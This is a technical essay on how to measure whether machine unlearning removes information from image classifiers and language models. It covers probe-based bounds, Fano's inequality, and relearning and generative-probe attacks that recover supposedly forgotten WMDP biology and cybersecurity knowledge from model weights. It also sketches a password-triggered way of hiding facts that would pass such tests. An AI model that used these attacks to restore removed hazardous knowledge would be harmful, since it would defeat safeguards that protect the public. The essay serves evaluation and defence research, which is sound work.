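If S is balanced and a probe errs on 10% of new texts, R carries at least 0.53 bit about S.

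A probe's loss gives a lower limit in the same way. For any probe f,

E[−log f(S|R)] = H(S|R) + E[D(p(·|R)‖f(·|R))],

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true probabilities of S given R and the probe's. The divergence is never negative, so H(S) minus the loss is at most I(S;R). The auditor can measure the loss but not the divergence, because nobody knows the true probabilities. A poor probe and an uninformative representation can therefore give the same loss.

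The gap between the measured value and I(S;R) can be as large as H(S). If the last layer gives every text its own vector, R identifies the text and therefore S. I(S;R) then equals H(S) even for the retrained reference, where the measured value was 0.002 bit. The probes measure usable information for logistic regression.

Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is a lower limit and regard this as a strength, since a high score is enough to fail a model. They are right if the probes really agree and the auditor measures the probes' loss on new texts. They also write that confidence in the unlearning grows as residual knowledge approaches zero, "potentially serving as a robust certificate", but a lower limit near zero is compatible with any amount of leakage. Elsewhere they correctly say that they cannot provide certified guarantees.

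### How large a lower limit can be

Even lower limits have a ceiling if they are to hold without assumptions about the data. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any method that turns N samples into a number and that, for every possible distribution, keeps this number at or below the true mutual information with probability at least 99%. They prove that for N ≥ 50 the number is then at most

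2 ln N + 5 nats

with probability at least 96%, however large the true value is. With 100,000 samples, the ceiling is about 28 nats, or 40 bits.

The proof relies on the birthday paradox. It starts with a distribution that has a vast number of rare values, keeps the most common values (several times N² of them), and replaces all the rest with the same number of new, equally likely values. Under either distribution, a sample of N will almost never contain the same rare value twice, so the pattern of repetitions looks the same. But the altered distribution has an entropy of only about 2 ln N plus a constant. A lower limit that holds for every distribution must also hold for the altered one, so it can't be much higher than that entropy.

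This ceiling doesn't matter when S is binary, because the true value is at most 1 bit. It hardly matters for a ten-digit number, since the ceiling exceeds the number's 33.2 bits once the auditor has about 8,200 samples. It does matter when S is a long text. McAllester and Stratos estimate that two news articles on related events share about 120 bits, and no assumption-free method could prove that from a realistic number of samples. Their estimate is the difference between two prediction losses, one without the related article and one with it. This method was accurate on synthetic data, giving 104 nats when the true value was 106, but its estimates are neither upper nor lower bounds. To fail a model, though, an auditor needs to prove only a few bits.

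### Why samples alone give no upper limit

A certificate needs an upper limit on I(S;R), and therefore a lower limit on H(S|R). McAllester and Stratos point out that a predictor's loss is an upper limit on entropy, and that a moderate number of samples is enough to measure this loss. A lower limit on entropy would prove that no predictor, however advanced, could achieve a loss below that limit, and they regard such proofs as infeasible.

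Their theorem does not settle the matter for a binary S, because its ceiling is far above 1 bit. The following derivation is not taken from their paper, but it adapts the birthday argument. Let R take T equally likely values, and compare two cases:

- S is a fair coin toss that has nothing to do with R, so I(S;R) = 0.
- Somebody has tossed a coin once for every possible value of R and written the results in a table. S is the entry for the current R, so R determines S and I(S;R) is almost exactly 1 bit.

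An auditor who doesn't have the table sees N pairs of R and S. If no value of R repeats, the labels are independent fair coin tosses in both cases, so no analysis can tell the two cases apart. The probability of a repeat is at most N(N − 1)/(2T), which is 0.5% for N = 100,000 and T = 10^12.

Any method whose upper limit holds with probability 99% for every distribution must return about 1 bit at least 99% of the time in the second case. It must therefore return about 1 bit at least 98.5% of the time in the first case, where the true value is zero. The same argument works for any uniform S, with log M in place of 1 bit. So if R takes far more than N² values, no assumption-free method can reliably give an upper limit below H(S). A hidden layer can easily have that many values, since 40 independent yes-or-no features give more than 10^12 combinations.

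The auditor could argue that no real network contains an arbitrary table with 10^12 entries, and so assume that S depends on R through a function simple enough for a small network to compute. The assumption would also have to exclude encryption with a short key, which is simple to compute, and the auditor cannot verify from samples that the assumption holds.

Two other assumptions do help, because the developer can make them true. One is that the representations contain noise of known strength, as in differentially private training. The other is that they take only a small set of possible values. If the developer rounds every representation to one of T = 1000 known vectors before releasing it, 100,000 samples are enough to estimate the probabilities well. McAllester and Stratos cite a result by Gregory and Paul Valiant that estimating entropy in such cases takes a number of samples proportional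 to only T/ln T. The drawback is that rounding removes detail from R.

### The Information Difference Index

Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning*, include the retrained reference in the measure itself. They study image classifiers, and S is whether an image belongs to the forgotten class. For each layer, they train a network to match features with the correct label rather than with labels from other images. The resulting score, called InfoNCE, is a lower limit on I(S;R). The Information Difference Index then compares three models:

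IDI = Σ (I_unlearned − I_retrained) / Σ (I_original − I_retrained),

where the sums run over the layers. A value of 0 means that the unlearned model matches the retrained one, and a value of 1 means that it matches the original.

A model's outputs can suggest that it has forgotten a class even when its earlier layers are unchanged. In one test, changing only the last layer of a classifier so that it never named the forgotten class took 6.2 seconds. Of six methods, this came closest to the retrained model under a membership inference attack, although every earlier layer was identical to the original model's and the IDI was therefore 1. In another test, a new last layer was attached to each model and trained on 2% of the data. The retrained model then recognised at most 41% of the forgotten class, but several unlearned models recognised more than 82%.

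The index can be too high or too low because it combines three lower limits, each of which may be too low by a different amount. Suppose the true sums are 1.0 for the original model, 0.6 for the unlearned one and 0.2 for the retrained one, so the index should be 0.5. If the estimate for the unlearned model is 0.2, the index is 0 and the unlearning looks perfect. If the estimate for the retrained model is 0, the index rises to 0.6. Adding up the layers can also hide a leak, since an excess in one layer can cancel a deficit in another.

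Negative values are hard to interpret for the same reason. The method EU-10 scored −0.349 on CIFAR-10. Jeon and colleagues call this over-unlearning, meaning that the model has lost more information than the retrained one, but the estimator may have missed some of the information that remains. Results also vary by dataset, with the method SCRUB scoring −0.056 on CIFAR-10 and 0.517 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

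If every photograph produces different features, the exact mutual information I(S;R) equals H(S) in all three models, and the index becomes zero divided by zero. The index can tell the models apart only because the trained networks fail to extract all the information. It is an informative measure of how easily someone could relearn the forgotten class, and it agrees with the test of new last layers, but it does not put an upper bound on what a stronger attacker could extract.

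### An upper bound that depends on assumed noise

*Representation Unlearning* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) takes the opposite approach and minimises an upper bound. It leaves the classifier's weights unchanged and inserts a small transformation f before the last layer, so that R becomes R′ = f(R). Training keeps R′ close to R for retained images and reduces I(R′;X_f), the information in R′ about which forgotten image X_f produced it. The bound assumes that R′ also contains Gaussian noise with variance 1 in every coordinate. For any fixed distribution q, I(R′;X_f) is then at most the average divergence of R′ from q. After some simplification, the bound is half the average squared distance between f(R) for a forgotten image and R for an image drawn from the whole dataset.

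A certificate needs an upper bound like this one, but this one is too loose. Even if f sends every forgotten image to the same point, so that R′ contains no information about which one it was, the distances to the other images remain, and the bound is at least half the total variance of R. With 512 features of variance 1, that is 256 nats, or about 369 bits. Identifying one of the 5,000 training images in a CIFAR-10 class takes only 12.3 bits.

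Choosing q to be a single Gaussian centred on that common point fixes this. The bound then becomes half the average squared distance between the transformed forgotten images and the point, which is zero when they all coincide. For example, an average squared distance of 0.02 gives a bound of 0.01 nat.

Both bounds hold only if the released system adds the noise. Almudévar and Ortega introduce it because the divergences are undefined without it, and they describe f as a linear map or a small network. Suppose f moves two forgotten images to 0.001 on either side of a common point. With noise of variance 1, R′ carries less than a millionth of a nat about which image it was. Without noise, anyone can multiply the difference by 1000 and tell the images apart every time. The training loss can therefore greatly overestimate the information that remains in the noisy system and greatly underestimate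 what remains in the system without noise.

The experiments show the difference between forgetting a class and forgetting individual records. On CIFAR-100, the method reduced accuracy on five forgotten classes from 71.2% to 0.2%, while accuracy on the others stayed at about 73%. When the task was to forget a random tenth of CIFAR-10's training images, a membership inference attack was right 57.7% of the time, compared with 58.0% on the original model and 54.2% on a retrained one. The paper states that R still encodes the forget set. The method therefore protects only against people who see the output through an interface and cannot read the hidden layers.

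### Attackers who choose the prompt

All these measures are averages over inputs the auditor picked, but an attacker can use others. *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Fu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) trains an image generator so that a second network, the discriminator, cannot tell from an image whether the prompt asked for an unwanted concept, such as a celebrity's face. Let S be 1 if the prompt contains the concept and 0 otherwise. The paper claims to prove that if the mutual information between S and the image is zero, it stays zero for every distribution of prompts, including those an attacker designs.

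XOR gives a counterexample to this. Let K be another bit of the prompt, for example whether it asks for black and white, and suppose that S and K are independent and each is 1 half the time. Suppose the image shows a certain mark exactly when S and K differ. Averaged over prompts, the mark appears half the time whether S is 0 or 1, so it carries no information about S. But if an attacker always sets K to 0, the mark appears exactly when S is 1, so it carries a full bit of information about S, although the model hasn't changed.

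The proof fails because it treats the relation between S and the image as a fixed property of the model, but that relation also depends on the distribution of the rest of the prompt. The same example refutes the paper's theorem that an erased concept cannot reappear in combination with an independent one. It also refutes the paper's claim that erasing several concepts separately erases them jointly, because the mark reveals whether S and K differ but nothing about either alone.

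The exact cancellation is artificial, but a rare prompt can cause the same problem without it. If one prompt in a million makes the model reveal a secret bit, the average leak is about a millionth of a bit, but an attacker who finds that prompt gets the whole bit every time.

Zero information about S is also the wrong target for this task. A generator that drew the celebrity's face for every prompt would meet it, because the image would contain no information about what the prompt asked for.

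Fu and colleagues also use Fano's inequality in the wrong direction. They claim that the leak is at most log(1/(1 − 2e)), where e is the error rate of the best possible discriminator. If that discriminator is always right, their bound is zero, but the true leak is all of H(S). If it performs at chance, their bound is infinite. For a balanced S, a correct upper limit is 1 − 2e bits, but a developer can't compute it from a trained discriminator, because the best possible one may have a much lower error rate and the developer can't rule that out from samples alone.

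The experiments support a weaker claim than the theorems. Adversarial prompts still succeeded 2.3% of the time, compared with 18.5% and 25.7% for two earlier methods. The paper also acknowledges that new paraphrases or composite prompts may bring back traces of an erased concept.

Protecting against chosen prompts requires a limit that holds for every prompt separately. Training with calibrated noise provides such a limit for facts stored in the weights, because it restricts how much anyone can learn about S from the whole model, whatever the prompt.

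## Testing removal with facts that cannot be guessed

Let S and K be independent fair bits, and let R = S XOR K, which is 0 when the bits agree and 1 when they differ. R alone reveals nothing about S, so I(S;R) is zero. But an attacker who also knows K can always recover S, so I(S;R|K), the information that R adds about S for someone who already knows K, is 1 bit. A limit on I(S;R) therefore does not limit I(S;R|K).

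### Fano's inequality with side information

When the attacker's guess depends on both R and K, Fano's inequality applies to the pair:

H(S|R,K) ≤ h(P_e) + P_e log(M − 1).

The information in the pair splits into what K provides and what R adds to it, I(S;R,K) = I(S;K) + I(S;R|K). For uniform S, the weak form is therefore

P_e ≥ 1 − (I(S;K) + I(S;R|K) + log 2) / log M.

A certificate needs a limit on both terms. If S has 1024 equally likely values, K provides 2 bits about S, and R adds 2 more, then every attacker is wrong at least 1 − (4 + 1)/10 = 50% of the time.

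If K and R are independent given S, as when K is a friend's tip about somebody's phone number, then I(S;R|K) is at most I(S;R), and a cap on the leak still holds. The cap can fail when K helped to produce R, as in the XOR example. The noise in differentially private training also helps to produce R, so the developer must keep the random numbers secret.

How much an attacker can learn about S also depends on how much information K contains, because I(S;R,K) is at most I(S;R) + H(K). A 10-bit password can reveal at most 10 bits beyond what R alone reveals. A longer key can reveal more, and an attacker may know a great deal. For example, an attacker who uses a language model to read another model's activations also has everything stored in that language model's weights.

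For an unlearned model, the most obvious key is the other facts the developer removed at the same time. Suppose every question has four possible answers, and unlearning moves each stored answer forward by the same secret number of places, wrapping from the fourth back to the first. If the answers are random and independent, an attacker can learn nothing about any one of them from the weights alone. But an attacker who also knows one true answer can work out the shift and decode the rest.

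### The attack

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) tests unlearning against an attacker who knows some of the removed facts. Deeb and Roger randomly split the removed facts into two groups, T and V, and give the attacker only T. The attacker trains the unlearned model on T, and the model is then tested on V. Here R is the model's weights, which can hold knowledge that its activations do not show. Deeb and Roger note that probes on models unlearned with RMU find little of the removed knowledge, although people can still extract it with carefully written prompts.

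They define removal as zero mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer to a question. For example, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different if the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948. The shift example shows that this definition must hold the other facts fixed. If the other answers are also treated as random, the shifted weights satisfy the definition even though anyone who knows one answer can recover all the others. With the other facts fixed, the condition becomes I(S;R|K) = 0.

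The test is informative because T and V are independent. If T contains no information about V, then I(S;K) is zero. The attacker computes the retrained model from R, K and some random choices, so by the data-processing inequality, any information the retrained model contains about V must have been in the original weights. If the attacker had trained on V itself, the correct answers might have come from the new training data.

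Fano's inequality then turns the accuracy a on four-choice questions into a lower limit on what the weights held:

I(S;R|K) ≥ 2 − h(a) − (1 − a) log₂ 3 bits.

An accuracy of 83%, for example, means that the weights held an average of at least 1.07 of the 2 bits in each answer. This calculation requires the answers to be uniformly random given everything the attacker knows.

### Datasets and results

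Deeb and Roger used four datasets, mainly with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model:

- Years asks when major events of the 20th century happened.
- MMLU is a general knowledge test. They grouped its subjects into ten categories with little overlap, used four for T and one for V, and told the unlearning methods to preserve the other five.
- WMDP-Deduped contains questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity. The original WMDP benchmark asks about some facts twice, so they filtered out similar questions, which left 785 of about 3,260.
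- Random Birthdays pairs randomly generated names with random birth years. The model had never seen these pairs, so they first fine-tuned it on them.

Each test used 628 questions for T and 157 for V. Unlearning used plain sentences, while the attack and the test used multiple-choice questions. The three unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU and training on random incorrect answers. Deeb and Roger tuned each method so that accuracy on the retained material fell by at most 5%.

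The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on V after retraining on T, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For the three datasets the model had learned in pretraining, the rate was above 88% for every method. Stronger unlearning did not reduce recovery much. On Years, accuracy after the attack stayed high even when RMU was so strong that accuracy on the retained material dropped to 25%.

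The recovery rate is slightly inflated because guessing alone raises it above zero. If the original model scores 70%, random guessing among four options already gives a recovery rate of 36%. A rate of 88% would mean an accuracy of about 62%, which keeps 81% of the original model's margin over chance. That is still strong evidence that most of the knowledge survived, provided nobody could have inferred the answers another way.

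Deeb and Roger ran three checks on the method:

- To test independence, they trained a model that had never seen the random birthdays on T. Its best accuracy on V was 31.2%, slightly above the 25% expected by chance. Choosing the best of many learning rates and training lengths probably explains much of the difference.
- To test whether the attack finds hidden facts, they taught the birthdays to the first half of a model's layers, then froze those layers and applied unlearning to the second half. The birthdays were therefore still in the weights. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, while accuracy on other random birthdays was 82%. Retraining on T brought the forgotten ones back to 83%.
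- They also attacked a model protected by RepNoise, a method designed to make such fine-tuning difficult. After trying many learning rates, they reached about the same accuracy as by retraining the original model.

### The correction

In the first version of Random Birthdays, a few names appeared twice with different birth years, and retraining recovered the unlearned birthdays. After a reviewer for the ICLR conference asked about the duplicate names, Deeb and Roger replaced them. The recovery rate then fell below 35% for gradient difference and for training on incorrect answers, but stayed high for RMU. If the original model scored close to 100%, a rate of 35% is about what a model that had never learned the birthdays would achieve. Deeb and Roger do not explain why a few duplicates made such a difference.

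The correction weakens the general claim that unlearning hides information without removing it. Random Birthdays is the only one of the four datasets where independence is certain rather than assumed, and it is now the one where the attack fails against two of the three methods. The evidence against RMU is stronger because the attack succeeded on Random Birthdays too.

It also casts doubt on benchmarks that teach a model invented facts and then remove them, such as TOFU. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes only superficial changes, which are easy to reverse, and recommend testing on knowledge from pretraining. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) nevertheless describes Random Birthdays as ideal for unlearning and uses it with the same attack. A low recovery rate on that dataset may be weak evidence of how well the method would remove knowledge from pretraining.

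Another possible explanation is that random facts have nothing in common, so retraining on some of them cannot bring back the others. Retraining on some birthdays did bring back others in the experiment with frozen layers, but there the same later layers hid all the birthdays, so the attack only had to undo one mechanism. If unlearning disrupts each birthday separately, the attack could fail even though the information is still there.

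### Tests since 2024

The 2024 recovery rates no longer describe the best unlearning methods. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the same attack on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The table compares RMU with their most elaborate method, which combines three techniques and avoids changing the directions in which the model's activations vary most. Scores are the average probability the model gives the correct answer, and chance is 25%.

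| Dataset | Original model | RMU before attack | RMU after attack | New method before attack | New method after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 68.4% | 33.0% | 64.3% | 25.9% | 30.9% |
| WMDP biology | 64.0% | 26.7% | 49.8% | 22.8% | 26.4% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 57.6% | 28.7% | 54.6% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

Xiao and colleagues attribute the difference to how quickly retraining reverses a change. In a simplified model of training, the fraction of the change reversed along one direction of the activations after n steps is about 1 − exp(−cvn), where v is the variance along that direction and c is a constant. In the time an attack takes to reverse 95% of the change along one direction, it reverses only about 3% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. Older methods mostly make changes along high-variance directions, which an attacker can reverse quickly.

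This shows that the attack is slow, but it doesn't show that the information is gone. Xiao and colleagues also argue that even unlimited retraining would not restore the low-variance directions, because different training examples push them in different ways and the effects cancel. But this argument also applies only to gradient descent, while I(S;R|K) includes information that any procedure could extract.

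The samples were also small. V contains a fifth of each question set, or about 29 of the 144 biology questions and 41 of the 203 cybersecurity questions, so differences of a few points between methods may be due to chance.

In a second attack from the same paper, the attacker also has the original model and trains the unlearned model to reproduce the original's activations on T, a threat that Xiao and colleagues call strictly stronger. Against the new method, the extra access did not consistently help. The attack recovered slightly less than ordinary retraining in cybersecurity (28.7% versus 31.6%) and slightly more in biology (28.0% versus 26.4%).

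The choice of optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights during training, can determine the result. In *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), three of five optimizer settings were too weak to count as an attack. Attackers who had the forgotten examples also recovered far more than those who had indirect substitutes.

Good scores before an attack can also be misleading. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that on three models, the methods that scored best before retraining worsened the most after it. On Zephyr-7B, retraining raised accuracy on the knowledge targeted by RMU from near chance to about 28 points higher. The gain after gradient ascent was 17 points, but gradient ascent had damaged the model so badly that retraining also raised its general accuracy from 26% to 55%. Part of the 17-point gain may therefore come from the repaired model guessing better. If the answers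 could not be guessed, repair alone could not explain the gain, because the answers would still have to come from the weights.

### Models that never saw the data

Retraining can also teach a model knowledge it never had, if the attacker supplies enough text on the subject. To judge whether an unlearned model relearns suspiciously fast, an evaluator therefore needs to compare it with a model trained from scratch without the removed text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) makes this comparison for a small model with 254 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia. It measures how many steps of training on biology text each model needs to reach the level of a model trained on the full dataset. The model unlearned with RMU needed 50 steps, a model trained without the biology articles needed 325, and a model trained without biology or related subjects needed 350.

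At about 260,000 tokens per step, RMU needed 13 million tokens and the filtered models needed 85 to 91 million. Wikipedia's biology articles contain about 137 million tokens, so RMU needed about a tenth of that amount and the filtered models more than half. The gap is good evidence that RMU left much of the knowledge in place. The paper's own method, which confines biology to a small set of weights during training and then sets those weights to zero, also took 350 steps.

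Larger models show the same advantage for filtering. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted relearning through 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of text on the subject, more than ten times as much as the unlearning methods in the comparison could withstand. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual medical words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. They report that this was about ten times as robust as a leading unlearning method.

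A developer can move an unlearned model closer to this standard by training a new model to imitate its outputs. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) adds noise to a copy of the unlearned model's weights, then trains the copy to match the unlearned model's outputs. It scores the result on a scale where 0 is the robustness of unlearning alone and 1 is that of filtering. More noise gives more robustness but requires more computing power. The data-processing inequality suggests why this works. If the copy started from pure noise, it could learn about S from the unlearned model only through the outputs, so knowledge hidden in the weights would be lost. With partial noise, the copy's weights can retain some of that knowledge.

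### What success and failure show

If T and V are independent and the attacker cannot guess V, recovery proves that the weights retained information. The evidence is weaker when multiple-choice questions are written in ways that give away their answers, even if the facts they test are independent. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. A model can learn this trick from T and apply it to V without knowing any biology. If the original model scores 70%, the trick alone gives a recovery rate of 66%.

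Failure to recover the facts in V shows only that this attack did not work. Deeb and Roger write that accuracy close to chance means the mutual information is probably low, but they acknowledge that retraining may fail if unlearning hides each fact in a different part of the model. In the extreme case, a developer could encrypt the facts in V and make the model decrypt them only when the prompt contains a long random password. Retraining on T would not reveal the password, so the model would pass the test even though anyone with the password could still read every fact.

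Deeb and Roger's formal goal is stricter than their test. The goal is to find the unlearning method that minimises the accuracy of the best possible attack, but an evaluator can try only some attacks.

### Facts that the retained data reveal

A fact may also follow from data that the developer kept. Suppose the forget set gives a scientist's birth year, and a retained article says she was 30 when she won a prize in June 1995. She must therefore have been born in 1964 or 1965. A model retrained without the forget set can infer this, so an attacker can guess the year correctly half the time even if the unlearned model matches the retrained one perfectly. To lower that rate, the developer would have to remove the article too, or make the model worse at using it.

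The data-processing inequality limits this leak. The retrained reference is computed from the retained data alone, so it carries no more information about S than those data do. But the retained data may contain more about S than the developer expects. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 learned some basic French from stray phrases in English documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* finds that ordinary filtering loses much of its effect when it misses even a small share of the unwanted text.

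Results from O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models show how hard it is to identify the source of a correct answer. The researchers removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining questions, the filtered models still scored 34% to 35%, compared with 43% for the unfiltered model and 25% for chance. The filtered models may have inferred some answers from the remaining biology texts, learned them from documents that the filter missed, or used subtler clues in the options. When they had to judge each answer without seeing the other options, they scored about chance, which suggests that clues in the options explain much of the higher score.

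The best remedy is to run the same attack on a retrained reference. If both models receive T and the unlearned model then does better on V, the difference cannot come from inference or from tricks that work equally well on both. Deeb and Roger ran this kind of control with a model that had never seen the random birthdays. The control is much more expensive for knowledge from pretraining, because it requires training a second model from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues spent up to $476,000 on computing for their pretraining runs, but they released matching models trained with and without the filtered text, and suggest using them to study unlearning.

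A reference does not help when the attacker can look up the answer. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models research abstracts that contained the answers, and the models then answered the biology questions well. Adding a defence that disrupts the model's processing of hazardous text prevented this, but not when the researchers also retrained the models. When K contains the answer, H(S|R,K) is zero, so Fano's inequality cannot guarantee that the attacker will make errors, whatever the developer has removed from R.

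## Generative probes on unlearned language models

Deeb and Roger's attack retrains the unlearned model. An attacker can also leave the model unchanged and train a separate decoder to turn the model's hidden representations into text. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh and colleagues use such decoders, which they call generative probes, to test whether unlearning removes an answer or only stops the model from giving it. They also prove a theorem about how much information can stay in R when almost none reaches the output, and they propose PARS, an unlearning method that trains a model to resist the probes.

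### Directions the output layer ignores

In its last step, a language model multiplies the final representation R by a matrix W and adds a constant vector. The result gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. The softmax function then makes each token's probability proportional to e raised to its logit. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities.

Moving R a distance t along a unit vector v changes the logits by t·Wv. Reisizadeh and colleagues call v ε-insensitive if every entry of Wv lies within ε of some common number. For example, if the vocabulary has three tokens and Wv = (0.51, 0.50, 0.49), then v is ε-insensitive with ε = 0.01. Moving R by 3 along v raises the logits by 1.53, 1.50 and 1.47. This changes the odds of the first token against the third by only about 6%, but anyone who reads R sees a shift of 3.

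### The two halves of the theorem

The theorem describes the final representation as

R = r₀ + (μ_S + ζ)v + ξ.

Here r₀ is the average representation, μ_S is the part of the position along v that depends on S, ζ is Gaussian noise with variance τ², and ξ is everything perpendicular to v. The first half of the theorem is a lower limit on the information in R:

I(S;R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ_S)/τ²).

N(μ_S) is the entropy power of μ_S, which is the variance of a Gaussian with the same differential entropy (the counterpart of entropy for continuous variables). To prove the limit, the researchers project R onto v, which leaves T = μ_S + ζ. By the data-processing inequality, I(S;R) is at least I(S;T), which equals the differential entropy of T minus that of the noise ζ. By the entropy-power inequality, the entropy power of a sum of independent variables is at least the sum of their entropy powers, so T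 has entropy power at least N(μ_S) + τ². A variable with entropy power N has differential entropy ½ log(2πeN), so subtracting the differential entropy of ζ from that of T gives the limit.

The second half is an upper limit on what the next token Z reveals to someone who already knows the context C, the text that the model has received:

I(S;Z|C) ≤ ε² Var(μ_S).

The proof compares two values of S under the same noise. Their logits differ by an amount shared by every logit, which doesn't change the softmax probabilities, plus at most ε times the distance between the two values of μ_S. If this remaining difference is at most d for every logit, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities is at most d²/2. Averaging this bound over two independent draws of μ_S gives the limit, because their average squared distance is twice the variance of μ_S.

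If μ_S is Gaussian with variance 9 and the noise has variance 1, R carries at least ½ log₂ 10 ≈ 1.66 bits about S. With ε = 0.01, the next token carries at most 0.0001 × 9 = 0.0009 nats, or about 0.0013 bits. R therefore carries more than a thousand times as much information about S as the next token does.

The upper limit applies to one sampled token. If an attacker samples a thousand times and the noise is fresh each time, the limits add up to 0.9 nats. If the interface returns exact logits instead of tokens, the attacker can usually solve for R, because a vocabulary normally has far more entries than R has coordinates. Repeated sampling is also a practical threat. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues report in *Leak@k* that sensitive information reliably resurfaces under sampling even when the model's single most likely answer doesn't reveal it.

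### Testing the theorem's assumptions

The following checks are not in the paper. The first concerns the noise terms ζ and ξ, which the proof of the upper limit requires to be independent of both C and S. The paper defines R as a deterministic function of the context, so fixing C fixes R, and ζ depends only on C and S. To also be independent of them, ζ would have to be constant. Then τ² would be zero, but the lower limit divides by τ². A lemma in the paper splits every representation into the parts the theorem needs, but it guarantees only that ζ averages zero for each value of S, not that ζ is Gaussian or independent.

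A deterministic R also makes the upper limit trivial. If C determines R, the next token can depend on S only through C, so I(S;Z|C) is zero for every output layer. That includes the output layer of the original model, which outputs the answer when prompted.

The second check concerns S. If S has M possible values, μ_S has at most M values. A variable with finitely many values has a differential entropy of minus infinity and an entropy power of zero, so the lower bound becomes ½ log 1 = 0, which is uninformative. This happens on all the benchmarks in the paper because there are only finitely many answers of limited length.

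For representations that actually are noisy, the theorem's main idea still holds, but it needs a different proof. Let S be +1 or −1 with equal probability, let μ_S = 3S, and let the noise have variance 1. The variance of μ_S is again 9, so the next token still carries at most 0.0009 nats. The theorem's lower bound is zero, but guessing S from the sign of T is wrong only 0.135% of the time, so the sharp form of Fano's inequality shows that R carries at least 0.985 bits.

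The idea also works without noise if an evaluator randomizes the fact during training and keeps the question fixed. S can then vary while C does not, and the upper limit holds as long as the rest of R is independent of S. In the example with ±3, S can be recovered exactly from a noiseless R, even though the next token carries almost no information about it. But real training runs also differ in many other ways, and those differences may not be independent of S.

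Experiments on classifiers support the same conclusion. *Suppression or Deletion* recovered forgotten classes by steering intermediate features, and *An Illusion of Unlearning?* reports that many unlearning methods succeed mainly because the last layer's features are no longer aligned with the classifier that takes them as input. Simple linear probes on those features recover nearly the original accuracy.

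However, a gap between R and the output does not by itself show that unlearning failed. *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that the hidden states of ordinary models also contain more information than their next-token predictions, and that a probe shows which information is available but not whether the model uses it.

### The probing experiment

Reisizadeh and colleagues train a separate decoder for each layer of an unlearned model to predict the next token of the forgotten text from that layer's representation. They train on 80% of the forget set and test on the other 20%. Training stops after 50 passes through the data, or earlier if three passes in a row bring no improvement. The table shows what they tested.

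| Benchmark | Model | Unlearning methods | How they score an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU: 400 questions about 20 fictitious authors | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | NPO, SimNPO, RMU | Whether it entails the true answer, as judged by a language-inference model |
| MUSE-News: 100 articles and 100 questions | Llama 2, 7 billion | Gradient difference, NPO, SimNPO, SURE, SAM | Overlap with the true text (ROUGE) |
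| WMDP biology, rewritten as open questions | Zephyr, 7 billion | Gradient difference, NPO, SimNPO, RMU | A grade from 1 to 4 from a language model |

NPO lowers the probability of the forgotten text more gently than gradient ascent does. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, give its loss as the average of

−(2/β) log σ(−β log(p/p₀)),

where p is the probability that the model now gives to a forgotten passage, p₀ is the original model's probability, and σ is the logistic function. At first, the loss pushes log p down as hard as gradient ascent does. With β = 0.1, the push has weakened to about 24% of its initial strength once log p has fallen by 20 nats, and to about 1% once it has fallen by 50. This is meant to keep the model from straying too far from the original. SimNPO is a simpler variant that drops the comparison with p₀. SURE comes from a paper on forgotten knowledge that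 returns when somebody rounds the model's weights to save memory.

SAM adds a defence against relearning to NPO. In relearning, as Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, define it, an attacker fine-tunes the unlearned model on a small part of the forget set. When they did this to Zephyr after NPO, a single pass over 20 to 60 forgotten samples was enough to undo the unlearning. Their defence minimises the forget loss at the worst point within a distance ρ of the current weights. To a first approximation, this worst-case loss is

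forget loss + ρ · (length of its gradient),

so training favours weights around which small changes barely affect the forgetting.

On TOFU, the probes recovered more from the hidden layers than the model's own output did for almost all unlearning methods. On MUSE-News, they recovered verbatim text from several layers. On questions about the articles, probes on the final layers scored higher than the model's own answers for every method. On WMDP, models unlearned with gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO scored close to zero when answering directly, but the probes still extracted what the paper calls substantial sensitive content.

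The comparison between probe and output is biased towards the probe, because the decoder has trained on four fifths of the forgotten answers and learned their style and format, while the unlearned model answers without this training. The reported split also includes no validation set for deciding when to stop training. If the researchers used the test questions for that decision, the probe scores are somewhat too high. The MUSE-News tests have only 20 articles and 20 questions, so a single item can move the average by five points.

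### RMU under linear and generative probes

The generative probes recovered much more from RMU, which perturbs the model's activations on hazardous text, than from SimNPO or NPO. Yet RMU looks best in multiple-choice tests of WMDP biology, where it has the lowest accuracy, at 31.2%, compared with 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for NPO. Multiple-choice accuracy is still a common measure of unlearning. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for example, treats about 25%, the level of random guessing, as ideal on WMDP.

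Linear probes had suggested the opposite about RMU. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) trained a linear probe at each layer on half of the biology and cybersecurity questions to predict which of the four options was correct. On the other half, the probes did only slightly better than chance. The paper concluded that unlearning had substantially altered the model rather than just hidden the knowledge. The paper's first version tested CUT, a forerunner of RMU. Reisizadeh and colleagues cite the result for RMU and conclude that linear probes can miss knowledge that remains.

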